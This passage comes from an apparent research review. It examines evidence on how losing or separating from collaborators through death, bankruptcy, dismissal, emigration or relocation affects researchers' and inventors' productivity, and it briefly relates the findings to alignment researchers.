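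The size of the yearly increase is much less certain than the existence of a loss. At the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase, the three losses would be about 7.5%, 8.5% and 9.5%, and the age of the partnership would hardly matter.

### Why closeness mattered here and not among stars' coauthors

In the study of star scientists, the loss did not differ significantly by how many papers a coauthor had written with the star or how recently. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different kinds of loss, because a star's ideas can help people who rarely work with the star, while an ordinary inventor contributes mainly through joint projects. Consistent with this, leaving out joint work removed about two thirds of the loss among inventors, but only about a third among the stars' coauthors.

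The two studies also measured closeness differently. The typical survivor in the patent data had filed half of all their patents with the person who died. The stars' coauthors had usually written only a few papers with the star, which must have been a small part of most of their careers. Counting joint work would have been a weak test among inventors too, since each additional joint patent, taken by itself, added only about $160 to an average yearly earnings loss of about $3,900.

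The study of stars also had few close pairs, and its estimates for them were too imprecise to rule out a substantial extra loss, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the patent data, co-inventors of stars, defined as inventors in the top 2% for citations, lost 15% of their patents and about $12,000 a year. Losing a star does more harm than losing an ordinary collaborator, but ordinary collaborators are far more common.

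### When the employer fills the gap

An employer who loses an inventor mid-project has good reason to help those who can finish it. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied this response in Germany, where social security records show who worked at which site and when. They found 845 inventors who had died unexpectedly at 60 or younger while working full-time, matched each to a similar living inventor, and followed everyone who had patented with either in the previous ten years.

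The survivors' patents fell by about 2% over the next five years, roughly a third of the American decline over the same period. The decline was about 5% for survivors who worked at a different site from the dead inventor, and there was none for those at the same site.

These percentages probably understate the losses. To keep years without patents in the analysis, Poege and colleagues added one to each yearly count before taking logarithms. Because the average was 0.9 patents a year, this roughly halves the measured percentage change. Correcting for it would bring the German average closer to the American one but would not explain why the loss was confined to survivors at other sites.

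Poege and colleagues argue that the survivors at the same site also lost team-specific capital but gained bargaining power, because the employer needed someone who already knew the work. It could keep such people by offering them more resources, better conditions or a promotion. In the first year after the death, these survivors were promoted to senior posts at a rate about 70% higher than the comparison group's, although the estimate rests on only 71 promotions across both groups. The increase appeared only where the dead inventor had held a senior post. Survivors were also much less likely to leave during the first six months, especially if they had done much of their patenting with the dead inventor and so could most easily take over.

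This account plausibly explains the promotions and the lower turnover. It explains the patents less well, because Poege and colleagues could not observe bargaining power or whether anyone received a larger budget. The career changes had also faded by about the third year, when the loss of patents appeared among survivors elsewhere. The extra resources would have had to remain effective long after the employer's urgent need had passed.

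The American data do not show the same pattern. Jaravel and colleagues found a loss of about 7% of patents among survivors with a different employer from the dead inventor and about 12% among those with the same employer, though the difference could be due to chance. Survivors with the same employer also lost about $4,100 a year in wages, whereas a stronger bargaining position should have raised their pay. Inside American firms, only coworkers who had never patented with the dead inventor seem to have gained. German employers may respond differently, or find it harder to hire replacements from outside.

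Even if the German explanation is right, it applies only to employers that survive and want the work to continue. When an employer closes a whole team, the 5% loss among surviving co-inventors at other sites is the better guide, because nobody was making up for what they had lost.

### Younger collaborators and newer knowledge

*Knowledge Transmission Within and Across Age Groups of Inventors* (Esposito, 2024) found larger losses after the deaths of younger collaborators, although the experience account implies that older ones should often be a serious loss, since they have had more time to build partnerships. The study covers 13,305 American inventors who died before 60 and 56,700 of their co-inventors. Survivors who lost a collaborator aged 20 to 44 later filed 8.6% fewer patents, and 13% fewer highly cited patents, than those who lost one aged 45 to 59. The loss was largest when the collaborator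 died between 30 and 44. It was no larger for collaborators who died in their twenties than for those who died at 45 to 59, perhaps because the youngest had not yet learned enough to pass much on.

Esposito then looked for characteristics of the dead collaborators that might explain the difference. Losses were larger when their patents had cited recent work, and when many other inventors had built on the same earlier patents. Neither the dead collaborator's productivity nor the number of patents the pair had filed together predicted the loss. Esposito concludes that younger inventors matter because they bring newer and more useful knowledge. In the equation for two researchers, the survivor's loss would then come mostly from the other person's missing knowledge and less from the working relationship.

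The evidence for this is suggestive. Adding the two measures of knowledge reduced the gap between losing a younger and an older collaborator by only about a quarter. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but the analysis had also lost a quarter of its inventors. Esposito found no effect for the number of joint patents. Jaravel and colleagues also found none once they included the share of patents in common, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Esposito left the share out on the grounds that the model already contained both numbers needed to calculate it, but a model that adds the two numbers separately cannot fully capture their ratio. When Esposito looked only at pairs with at least two recent joint patents, the extra loss from a younger collaborator's death nearly doubled, to 16%, which suggests that closeness matters in these data too.

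Esposito also reports that survivors filed 36% fewer patents per year after losing a collaborator aged 45 to 59, and fewer still after losing a younger one. This drop combines the effect of the loss with the ordinary decline in patenting as careers wind down, because the study compares two groups of bereaved inventors and has no group that lost nobody. Jaravel and colleagues removed that decline and estimated an effect about a quarter as large.

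### Lost knowledge and lost opportunity

Most of the 9% fall in patents occurred because survivors could no longer start new inventions with the co-inventor who had died. This would have happened even if the pair had no special knowledge in common. It does not explain why the survivors did not make up for the loss with other work.

Double-counting joint patents cannot explain the 15% fall that Jaravel and colleagues report after eight years, because their measure divides each patent's citations among its inventors. Giving every inventor full credit could exaggerate the loss. Suppose A and B each file one patent a year alone and two together, and a joint patent takes each of them half as much time as a patent filed alone. When B dies, A has time for one more patent alone, so A's yearly total drops from three to two. Yet working together had produced nothing extra, since the two could have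 filed the same four patents a year by working separately. If credit is divided, A has two patents' worth a year both before and after the death.

Survivors' patents without the dead inventor fell by about 3%. These should have risen if survivors could have used the freed time equally well with other people. The drop is the clearest sign that they lost knowledge or advice, because the dead inventor would have had no formal part in these projects.

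The missing joint patents are harder to interpret because patent records cannot distinguish between several possible causes. Some patents would have depended on habits and understanding that the two inventors had built up together, as the larger losses in close pairs suggest. Others would have depended on a skill that only the dead inventor had, or on a project that the employer then dropped. Survivors' earnings fell by 4% while their citation-weighted patents fell by 15%, so some may have turned to other work that their employers valued. The gap could also mean that pay responds only weakly to patents.

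Collaborators who disperse can sometimes still work together. Jaravel and colleagues studied teams that applied for a patent in 2002, looking at the members' other patents from 1997 to 2007. About 30% of these other patents also named another member of the team, as did 22% of those that belonged to a different owner, usually another employer.

The German data suggest that co-inventors who separate also keep some of the benefit of their relationship. About 60% of the pairs at different sites had worked at the same site until at least one of them moved. Survivors at different sites still produced about 5% fewer patents after the other inventor died. If moving apart had already ended the benefits of knowing each other, the death would have had little effect in most of these pairs.

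For an average pair of inventors, then, 9% is best treated as an upper estimate of what each would lose by separating. The loss would approach 9% only if they stopped advising each other as well as working together. For close pairs the upper estimate is around 14%, and someone who loses several close partners at once could lose more.

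## Teams broken up by bankruptcy, dismissal and lost funding

When a company fails or scientists emigrate, team members usually survive and many continue research elsewhere, so these events resemble a pause more closely than deaths do. The best studies compare people who went through the same upheaval but lost different numbers of collaborators. Studies of American inventors, German scientists in the 1930s and Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s all found that some people who lost close collaborators became less productive. For the inventors and the German scientists, output largely recovered within about five years, which did not happen after the deaths of star scientists or co-inventors.

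### Inventors whose employers went bankrupt

Baghai and colleagues followed about 12,000 American inventors whose employers filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. They included anyone who had worked for the firm in the three years before the filing, so that they also captured people who expected trouble and left early. They compared these inventors with others whose employers had not yet gone bankrupt but later would.

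The researchers measured how much each inventor relied on colleagues by calculating "team dependence", the share of the inventor's patents, up to the year before the bankruptcy filing, that also named another inventor at the failed firm. Someone with ten patents, six of them with colleagues, scores 0.6. The average was about 0.5. The score does not reflect the number of joint patents, so an inventor whose only patent named a colleague scores 1, as does one with forty joint patents and none alone.

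The average inventor produced about 4% fewer patents in the ten years after a bankruptcy filing than in the ten years before. Citations per patent fell by about 3%, although that could be due to chance. The drop in patents began in the year of the bankruptcy filing and reached 6% by the third year. The estimates for later years are no smaller, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

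Bankruptcy broke up many teams, though far from all. For each inventor, Baghai and colleagues identified the coworkers with whom the inventor had patented four years earlier, and checked whether more than three quarters of them were still at the same firm. The likelihood of this fell by about 20 percentage points in the year of the filing, a drop of roughly a third, and by about 25 points in the following year. It was back to normal from the third year, but the measure is always based on coworkers from four years earlier, so it gradually shifts to teams formed after the bankruptcy. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the old teams reunited.

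### The extra loss among inventors who worked in teams

Inventors who had never patented with colleagues at the failed firm showed no significant fall in output. Compared with them, inventors who had always patented with colleagues suffered an extra loss of about 6% of their patents and 10% of their citations per patent. These team inventors had been more productive before the bankruptcy. Among the most prolific 10% of inventors, Baghai and colleagues also found that team inventors lost more patents than others, so the result does not come only from weak inventors who had relied on strong partners.

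Baghai and colleagues also compared inventors from the same firm in the same year, and each inventor with his or her own earlier record, to exclude the damage that the firm's failure did to everyone. The extra loss was then about 5% of patents and still 10% of citations per patent. The two groups' output had moved in parallel until the year of the filing.

These figures leave out people who gave up inventing, because the data follow each inventor only until their last patent. Two years after the filing, 67% of the inventors were still patenting, and after five years half were. Those who had always patented with colleagues were 12 percentage points less likely to be active after two years than those who never had, which works out at roughly 61% against 73%. If all of them had been equally productive, quitting alone would have cut the team inventors' combined output by about 16% relative to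 the others.

Some of these inventors may have kept inventing but protected their work through secrecy instead of patents. Baghai and colleagues point out that it is hard to see why team inventors would have done this more often. The gap in survival shrank to about 5 percentage points after five years.

Among inventors who kept patenting, the extra loss of patents was small in the first year after the filing, about 7% in the second to fourth years, and about 4% on average from the fifth year onwards. The extra loss of citations per patent was 17% to 19% in the second to fourth years and 9% after that. Baghai and colleagues conclude from their graphs that most of the damage subsided after about five years, but the graphs cover only inventors who had started patenting at least ten years before the filing. The recovery looks less complete in the full sample. Part of it could also reflect who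 stopped patenting. If the inventors who suffered most dropped out, the average among the rest would rise even if nobody had recovered.

### Why the true loss is probably larger

The 6% figure almost certainly understates the fall in the team inventors' patents, because Baghai and colleagues used the same logarithmic measure as the German study of co-inventors' deaths. The inventors averaged about three quarters of a patent a year, so the percentage fall in actual patents would be a little over twice the reported figure.

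As a check, Baghai and colleagues also analysed the plain number of patents. Their estimate implies that inventors who had always worked with colleagues filed about 26% fewer patents than they would have if they had fared like inventors who had never worked with colleagues. This effect is in the same direction as their main result but larger, although they describe the two as similar. The difference is probably partly because the plain count gives more weight to prolific inventors.

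The evidence that a bankruptcy as a whole does less harm to an inventor's output than a co-inventor's death is weak. Baghai and colleagues suggest that the loss is smaller after a bankruptcy because the labour market helps to keep productive teams together. But for an inventor who had filed half of his patents with colleagues, which is about the average, the plain-count estimate implies a loss of about 14%, compared with an average loss of 9% after a co-inventor's death. Each separation could still do less harm than a death, because an inventor may lose several partners in a bankruptcy.

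### Liquidation, takeovers and non-compete clauses

Many firms that file for bankruptcy stay open. Baghai and colleagues traced the outcome of 526 cases. In 221 the firm carried on independently, in 178 it went into liquidation, in 91 another industrial company bought it, and in 36 a financial buyer such as a private equity fund did. The table gives the extra change in output for inventors who had always patented with colleagues, compared with those who never had. Because it uses the logarithmic measure, the patent figures are probably too small, but they can still be compared with one another.

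| Circumstances | Patents | Citations per patent |
|---|---|---|
| All bankruptcies | −5% | −10% |
| Firm liquidated | −9% | −20% |
| Firm not liquidated | −4% | −8% (not significant) |
| Bought by an industrial firm | +4% | +6% |
| Not bought by an industrial firm | −6% | −13% |
| State strictly enforces non-compete clauses | −7% | −17% |
| State enforces them weakly or not at all | −3% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

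Liquidation is the closest parallel to the closure of a research team. In the year of the bankruptcy filing, an inventor's chance of still working with most of the old team fell by about 45 percentage points if the firm was heading for liquidation, and by 14 points otherwise. The extra loss of output was also about twice as large in liquidations. This is consistent with the breakup of the team causing the loss, although liquidation also does more damage to projects and equipment.

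Team inventors suffered no extra loss when another industrial firm bought their employer. Such a buyer can keep both the people and their laboratory. In the year after the bankruptcy filing, the chance of staying with most of the team fell by about 7 percentage points in these cases, compared with 31 in other cases. But a firm with strong teams and promising projects is more likely to attract an industrial buyer, so its inventors might have done well anyway.

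Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join a rival or start one. American states differ in how far their courts enforce these clauses, and California's courts do not enforce them at all. A clause could hold a team together by keeping its members at the restructured firm, or it could stop them from moving to a new employer as a group. The second effect seems to have been stronger. In states with strict enforcement, the chance of staying with most of the team fell by a further 14 to 19 percentage points over the first three years.

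It is less clear that the clauses reduced team inventors' output. The table shows their extra losses relative to inventors who had worked without colleagues. When Baghai and colleagues analysed all the states together, inventors who had always worked in teams did about equally well in strict and lenient states. The gap was wider in strict states mainly because those who had worked without colleagues did better there.

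### Partners who moved together

Some inventors kept their partnerships by moving to a new employer together. Baghai and colleagues examined more than two million pairs of inventors who had worked for the same failed firm and continued to patent. Only 1% of the pairs moved to the same new employer, but most pairs had never filed a patent together. The chance of moving together roughly doubled with each standard-deviation increase in the share of patents that a pair had in common. It was also higher if other inventors had often cited the pair's joint patents.

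Either employers recognise the value of good partnerships, or good partners look for work together. Baghai and colleagues state in their abstract that joint moves limit the loss of output. This is plausible, but they show only which partners moved together, and do not compare their later output with that of similar partners who separated. If joint moves do preserve output, then the partners who would lose most by separating are also the most likely to stay together. A break-up that prevented this would cause a greater loss of output than the average after a bankruptcy.

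### Other reasons why team inventors might suffer more

Baghai and colleagues acknowledge that neither bankruptcy nor team membership is random, and warn that they cannot isolate why team inventors lost more. Other losses from bankruptcy may have been greater for people who worked in teams. For example, they may have had more firm-specific capital, or found it harder to get a job in the same industry or move to another city.

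Several tests make some of these explanations less likely. The extra loss hardly changed when Baghai and colleagues took account of how long each inventor had worked for the firm, although firm-specific capital should build up over time. The loss was just as large at companies that spent relatively little on research, where poor inventions are less likely to have caused the bankruptcy. Inventors who switched to a different technical field after the bankruptcy had no fall in output on average, though they may have been unusually adaptable people.

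None of these tests fully accounts for differences in projects and equipment. Inventors may work in teams because their projects are too large for one person, and large projects are probably more likely to need special equipment or to stop when the money runs out. Comparing inventors from the same firm cannot remove these differences. The bankruptcy results are therefore good evidence that people who work in teams suffer more when their employer fails, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from losing team-specific capital.

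### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934 it had removed about 14% of the country's university physicists, 13% of its chemists and 18% of its mathematicians. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) studied what happened to the scientists who kept their posts, using publications from 1925 to 1938 in the leading journals of the time. The government did not base the dismissals on how these remaining scientists were performing, so the dismissals are a cleaner natural experiment than bankruptcy.

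The dismissals affected departments very unevenly. The University of Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its chemists, according to an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008). Some scientists lost coauthors at other universities while their own department remained intact. These differences made it possible to estimate the effect of losing a collaborator separately from the effect of losing a colleague in the same department.

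A scientist who lost a coauthor of average quality published about 13% less in physics and 16.5% less in chemistry. The drop was larger if the coauthor had been better than average. Waldinger could not estimate the effect in mathematics, where joint papers were so rare that only one of the remaining mathematicians had lost a coauthor.

Scientists lost output only if they had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. This pattern, unlike the one among star scientists' coauthors, is what we would expect if people mainly lose a working relationship rather than a source of ideas.

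Part of the fall must be the joint papers that the two would have written. But Waldinger found in the earlier version that scientists who lost a high-quality coauthor also published fewer papers without that person. The best coauthors, at least, seem to have contributed to papers that did not list them as authors.

Physicists who lost a prolific coauthor published less for some years and then recovered before the data end in 1938. Chemists also recovered towards the end of the period, though their output had begun to slip slightly before 1933. These recoveries appear in simple graphs of average output, which are less reliable than the main estimates.

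These separations were far more complete than most. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated almost at once, and Waldinger notes that further work with colleagues in Germany then became extremely difficult. Most of those who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves. For the scientists who kept their posts, a coauthor's dismissal usually ended the partnership as completely as a death would have. The estimates of 13% and 16.5% therefore probably overstate the loss for researchers who can still call each other after they part.

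**Losing a department colleague.** Scientists whose departments lost many people, or very good people, published as much as those whose departments lost nobody. The result was the same when Waldinger counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. Theoretical physicists and mathematicians showed no loss either. They did not need laboratories, so gains from taking over those of departed colleagues are unlikely to have hidden a loss among them. The published article, Waldinger (2012), also reports no effect from local colleagues, however eminent. Its abstract does not mention the coauthor estimates, which come from the working papers.

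The comparison supports only a narrow claim, that team-specific capital belongs to people who do research together and not to everyone who works in the same building. Only about 3% to 5% of these scientists' papers had a coauthor with a teaching post in the same department, so most department colleagues were not a team. Many professors did work closely with their assistants and doctoral students, but the data exclude these younger researchers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people who work side by side have little to lose.

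Junior researchers may depend more on those around them. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local faculty strongly affected how PhD students fared, but did not affect professors. Professors could rely on a network of coauthors at other universities, which students had yet to build.

### The emigration of Soviet mathematicians

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, examined how their departure affected the publications of those who stayed. For each person who stayed, they calculated separately what share of coauthors, department colleagues, and people who worked on the same topics had left. They then compared output before and after 1992, using data from 1982 to 2008.

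Funding for Soviet science collapsed in the same years, but that affected mathematicians whether or not their coauthors had emigrated. A harder problem is that the emigrants had published twice as many papers as those who stayed, and people with such productive coauthors are probably unusual themselves.

Borjas and Doran dealt with this by using the fact that Jewish mathematicians had extra reasons to leave, since they faced discrimination at home and Israel offered them citizenship. Of the mathematicians with surnames listed in an encyclopedia of Russian Jews, 17.4% emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. A mathematician with many Jewish coauthors was therefore likely to lose more of them, for reasons unrelated to how his own work was going. Economists call a source of variation like this an instrument.

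The results differed greatly between the three groups:

- **Coauthors.** The average mathematician showed no detectable loss. But among the 5% with the best coauthors, judged by how much those coauthors had published, output fell by about 8% for every 10% of coauthors who emigrated.
- **Department colleagues.** There was no consistent effect, as in Germany.
- **People working on the same topics.** For every 10% who left, the mathematicians who stayed published about 7% more.

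Researchers who lost others working on the same topics probably gained because they faced less competition. Soviet researchers often waited years for a post to become vacant, and emigration suddenly opened up both posts and space in journals. Those who stayed also published more in leading international journals, so their gain did not come only from the space freed in domestic ones.

The same thing may have happened when coauthors left. If a mathematician lost a partner but inherited a post or a graduate student, the estimate combines the loss with the gain. An estimate of zero could then reflect a real loss of team-specific capital offset by such gains. People whose whole team loses its funding would not get these gains.

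Borjas and Doran's result for average coauthors does not rule out losses as large as those in Germany, although they call it a precisely estimated zero. For someone who lost a third of his coauthors, it is compatible with anything from about 17% fewer papers to 12% more, relative to the average of 0.8 papers a year.

The figure of 8% for those with the best coauthors is probably too high. Borjas and Doran calculated it from the same average of 0.8 papers a year, and mathematicians with excellent coauthors probably published more than that to begin with. Their output clearly fell, though, and they also wrote fewer papers that had no emigrant coauthor. Borjas and Doran suggest that these mathematicians missed the casual conversations in which people test ideas and pass on tacit knowledge.

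The Soviet case also shows how much distance alone can weaken a partnership. After 1992, people on both sides were free to write to each other and publish together, but pairs' joint papers fell much more steeply when one partner had emigrated than when both had stayed.

The emigrants' average output rose from about 1.3 papers a year in the decade before 1992 to 1.7 afterwards, while the output of those who stayed fell from 0.6 to less than 0.5. This suggests that better resources can outweigh the loss of old partners. It doesn't show that separation is harmless, because the emigrants were an exceptional group who moved to much richer institutions.

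### How long the losses lasted

The recoveries after bankruptcies and dismissals are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the experience view. If that version were right, new partnerships would remain less productive than the old ones for as long as the old ones would have lasted.

Continued help from former partners could explain why dispersal does less lasting damage than death among the American inventors, but it cannot explain the recovery in Germany, where contact had almost ceased. New partnerships may become productive faster than the study of co-inventors' deaths implies, or the benefits of time together may level off after a few years. Some of the apparent recovery may also be due to people dropping out of the data.

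The loss from dispersal probably fades for researchers who find new colleagues and keep working. It lasts longer when people leave research, which team inventors were especially likely to do in the first two years. The table lists the estimates, with the death of a co-inventor for comparison. The percentages come from different measures of output, so small differences between them mean little.

| Shock | Who was lost | Effect on output | Time to recovery |
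|---|---|---|---|
| Death of an American inventor | One co-inventor | −9% of patents on average | None; loss still growing after eight years |
| Bankruptcy of an American employer | Some or all colleagues | −3% to −4% on average; a further −6% of patents and −10% of citations per patent for those who always worked with colleagues | Extra loss mostly gone after about five years, less clearly in the full sample |
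| Liquidation of an American employer | Usually most colleagues | A further −9% of patents and −20% of citations per patent for those who always worked with colleagues | Not estimated separately |
| Dismissals in Nazi Germany | A recent coauthor of average quality | −13% in physics, −16.5% in chemistry | Within about five years |
| Dismissals in Nazi Germany | Department colleagues | None detected | Not applicable |
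| Emigration from the former Soviet Union | Coauthors of ordinary quality | None detected, but imprecise | Not applicable |
| Emigration from the former Soviet Union | 10% of coauthors, for those with the best coauthors | About −8% | Not estimated; average for the years to 2008 |

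## Moves of researchers, groups and laboratories

Researchers change jobs far more often than their collaborators die or their employers go bankrupt. These moves help show how much of a person's performance goes with them, because we can compare the same person's work in two places. But a move usually changes the employer, the equipment and the colleagues at once, and people choose when and where to go and sometimes whom to take. Some of the most direct evidence on moving alone or with colleagues comes from Wall Street.

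### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts study the companies in an industry and advise investors which shares to buy. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, examined 1,052 star analysts who worked for 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. In the Harvard Business Review version (2004), an analyst is a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in the industry in any of those nine years. An analyst's skill seems easy to transfer, since the same person can follow the same companies from another bank.

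Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that stars who switched employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. The decline depended on where they went and whether colleagues moved with them.

| Type of move | Change in the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest falls |
| Alone | Among the largest falls |
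| Between banks with equal capabilities | Fall lasting two years |
| To a bank with better capabilities | No significant fall |
| With other team members | No significant fall |

Analysts who moved between equally good banks had to learn how the new one worked, and their performance took two years to recover. They seem to have lost firm-specific capital. Those who brought colleagues also had to learn how a new bank worked, but they kept some of their team-specific capital, and their performance did not fall significantly. The publisher's summary, *Hiring away star performers from competitors?* (2008), combines the two kinds of capital and describes firm-specific skill as partly embedded in relationships with colleagues. The results for joint moves suggest that the two are worth distinguishing.

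This comparison does not isolate the effect of moving with colleagues. A bank that hires a whole team has probably committed more money to the work than one that hires a single analyst, and people whose colleagues will follow them may be better at their jobs in ways that a ranking doesn't measure. Some of the average fall could also be a return to normal, if analysts tend to get offers after unusually good years. A return to normal is less likely to explain the difference between solo and joint moves, unless the solo movers had been luckier beforehand.

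Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria also report that the group a star joined functioned much worse afterwards, and that many stars soon left again. Studies that follow only the person who moved would miss the effect on the group.

In *Transferable skills?* (2011), a column for IESE Insight, Groysberg writes that female stars were an exception and often continued to do well after a move. He suggests that because men dominated the networks inside banks, women had learned to rely on their own abilities and so had less to lose by leaving. But he also says that women chose new employers more carefully, which would have helped them even if internal networks had no value.

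### Surgeons and basketball players

Some heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital during the same period. A surgeon's general skill is the same at each hospital, so comparing results across hospitals is a useful test of whether performance also depends on the hospital. Huckman and Pisano (2006), quoted in Healthcare Economist (2009), found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations he or she had recently performed there, but did not improve significantly with operations performed elsewhere. They offer preliminary evidence that surgeons benefit from familiarity with a particular hospital's "assets".

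Those assets could include equipment, procedures and people. A surgeon who operates often at one hospital gets to know its anaesthetists and nurses, so we can't tell from the result whether the surgeon had built up firm-specific or team-specific capital. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because doctors may send more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where the surgeon already gets the best results.

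*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* covers 71 heart and chest surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new operation became available. Experience with that exact operation improved their performance more than experience with related ones, but it was less transferable to other hospitals.

Saxton, Campbell and Banerjee (2013), in *Resetting the Shot Clock*, divided a player's human capital into a part tied to the location and a part tied to particular colleagues. They studied both using transfers in the American professional basketball league. Transfers make the two parts easier to distinguish because a player who transfers loses both, while the players who stay lose only a familiar teammate. Players who moved performed worse. Research on job moves, including this study, has found that moving with a coworker helps, and inventors' joint moves after bankruptcies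 suggest that some partners try to get this benefit.

Basketball and surgery are poor models for most research. Basketball players, or a surgeon and an anaesthetist, must respond to each other within seconds and repeat similar actions hundreds of times, whereas researchers can take a week to answer each other's messages. Familiarity with a partner's timing should therefore matter less in research, except in experimental work that depends on practised handling, such as the sapphire measurements that the Glasgow physicists struggled to reproduce.

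Analysts are a closer match. They work in small groups, spend months on the same questions and publish their conclusions under their own names. But they also depend on the bank's sales staff and clients, and mathematicians have no equivalent. All three jobs also differ from research because the task is known in advance. A research partnership may be most valuable for choosing a problem that nobody else has noticed, and we can't measure that by counting baskets or surviving patients.

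Alignment researchers probably vary a great deal in how much their work depends on a particular workplace or colleague. Someone whose experiments rely on one company's unreleased models and internal tools is in a similar position to the surgeon who is used to one hospital. A theorist who works at a whiteboard with one colleague may depend heavily on that colleague but depends little on the workplace.

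### Inventors whose collaborators moved away

Sharoni (2023), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, found that after an inventor moved to another part of the United States, former co-inventors who stayed put filed about 9% more patents a year than they otherwise would have. By contrast, Jaravel and colleagues had found a fall of about the same size when a co-inventor died.

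Sharoni matched patents to the online professional profiles of about 300,000 inventors to date moves even in years when an inventor filed no patents. A move meant going from one of the country's 179 economic areas to another, and the average distance was about 980 miles. Sharoni then adapted the placebo method from the study of co-inventors' deaths, matching movers to other inventors by number of patents, year of first patent and technical field, and compared 23,553 former collaborators of the movers with 15,401 former collaborators of the matched inventors.

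The gain became statistically significant about three years after the move and levelled off after about six. The table gives the results for different groups of stayers. Sharoni adjusted the citation counts for the year and technical field of each patent.

| Stayers | Change in patents | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | +9% | +15% |
| All, leaving out patents with the mover | +9% | +15% |
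| More than one earlier joint patent with the mover | +32% | +61% |
| One earlier joint patent with the mover | +6% (not significant) | +10% (not significant) |
| Mover ended up more than 714 miles away | +13% | +22% |
| Mover ended up closer | +6% (not significant) | +8% (not significant) |
| Few or no earlier collaborators at the destination | +10% (10% level) | +21% |
| Many earlier collaborators at the destination | +9% (not significant) | +14% (not significant) |

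Sharoni argues that the mover connects stayers to the new place. Before the move, 4.4% of stayers had a collaborator in the destination area. Afterwards 19.6% did, or 11.3% not counting the mover. Stayers also cited patents from the destination about 11% more than the comparison group did. If the mover switched to a new technical field, stayers were about 13% more likely to patent in it too.

These figures are good evidence that information still flows between people after they separate. Fewer than one in five stayers had any collaborator in the destination area after the move, so most of them probably never patented with the mover again. The gain must have come largely from work they did without the mover.

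The evidence that new information caused the gain is weaker. If it did, stayers who already knew people at the destination should have gained much less, but they gained an estimated 0.056 extra patents a year, compared with 0.048 for the other stayers. Sharoni reports a p-value of 0.09 for the difference, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. The difference between long and short moves could also easily be due to chance.

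Another possibility is that stayers inherited a budget or a post from the person who left, as some Soviet mathematicians seem to have done. Sharoni points out that stayers gained only if they were the same sex as the mover, which we wouldn't expect if inheritance explained the gains. The difference between same-sex and opposite-sex stayers is significant only at the 10% level for patents, and is not significant for citations.

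Even if the 9% gain is real, it is weak evidence about what happens when a whole team disperses. At least half of the pairs had only one joint patent, so they had hardly been teams. The larger gain for closer pairs is the most surprising result if one expects separation to destroy team-specific capital, but it comes from a small group and is compatible with anything from about 1% to 63% more patents. Sharoni also left out inventors who had patented with more than one mover, which made the comparison cleaner but removed the people whose teams had scattered.

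About three quarters of the movers went to an area with more inventors in their field, and those who stayed behind gained more when the mover joined a larger cluster. People who lose their jobs together may instead have to take whatever work is available, and then nobody is left at the old laboratory to benefit from the news they send back.

Sharoni did not measure the movers' own output. Only 53% of them patented again, although some had moved too recently for the data to include their later patents.

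### How much the employer contributes

In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021) used 37 years of American patents to test whether most of an inventor's success comes from the firm. If it does, a good inventor who moves to a weak firm should soon look ordinary. The data cover more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to a summary from NYU Stern, the business school where two of the researchers work.

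The method relies on inventors who patent for more than one firm and with different partners. In simplified form, it divides output into four parts:

*Output* = *inventor* + *co-inventors* + *firm* + *unexplained*

The inventor's part is what stays constant when that person changes firms and partners. The firm's part is what its inventors have in common after allowing for each one's ability. The co-inventors' part reflects how productive the partners are in general.

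Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues estimate that inventors' human capital is 5 to 10 times as important as firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. An earlier version of the paper estimated 4 to 5 times. Both estimates are evidence against a large average loss from changing employer, at least for inventors who move between companies like those studied.

The ratio understates the importance of firms because it compares variances, which are squared quantities. Measured in standard deviations, a typical difference between firms has about 32% to 45% of the effect of a typical difference between inventors. An inventor who moved from an average firm to a distinctly worse one could therefore lose a noticeable amount of output.

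The method also cannot detect the effect of anything that all the firms provide equally. If every company in the data gave its inventors a laboratory, laboratories would explain none of the differences between the companies, even though an inventor without one might produce nothing. Losing access to a frontier AI developer's computing power would be a bigger change than most of the moves in these data.

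We can learn even less from the result about the effect of parting from collaborators. Suppose that A would produce three patents a year alone but produces four when working with B. The two move together to another firm, and A's output stays at four. If they have always worked together, the calculation may attribute all four patents to A's human capital, because A produced four at both firms. When A later moves without B, A's output falls to three, because the fourth patent depended on working with B.

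If A and B had also worked with many other people, the calculation could better estimate what each brings to any partnership. But the equation adds up separate contributions and has no term for how well two particular people work together, so part of that effect would end up in the unexplained remainder. A small contribution from firms is therefore compatible with a large contribution from particular partnerships.

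This also helps to reconcile the findings on inventors with those on star analysts, whose performance did fall when they changed employers. The analyst study measured how much the average star lost by moving, while the inventor study examined what accounts for the differences between inventors. If moving reduced everyone's output by 10%, the best inventors could still be far ahead of the rest.

### Laboratories at Jussieu

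The people in all of these moves had some choice about where to go, but asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced whole laboratories to change buildings. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses these relocations as a natural experiment. The building work limited where the university could put each laboratory, so some became neighbours and others were separated for reasons that had little to do with their research.

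When two laboratories came to share a location, they became about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. Most of this increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had difficulty finding each other. Neighbouring laboratories that separated did not collaborate any less afterwards. Proximity therefore seems to matter more for finding a collaborator than for continuing to work with one.

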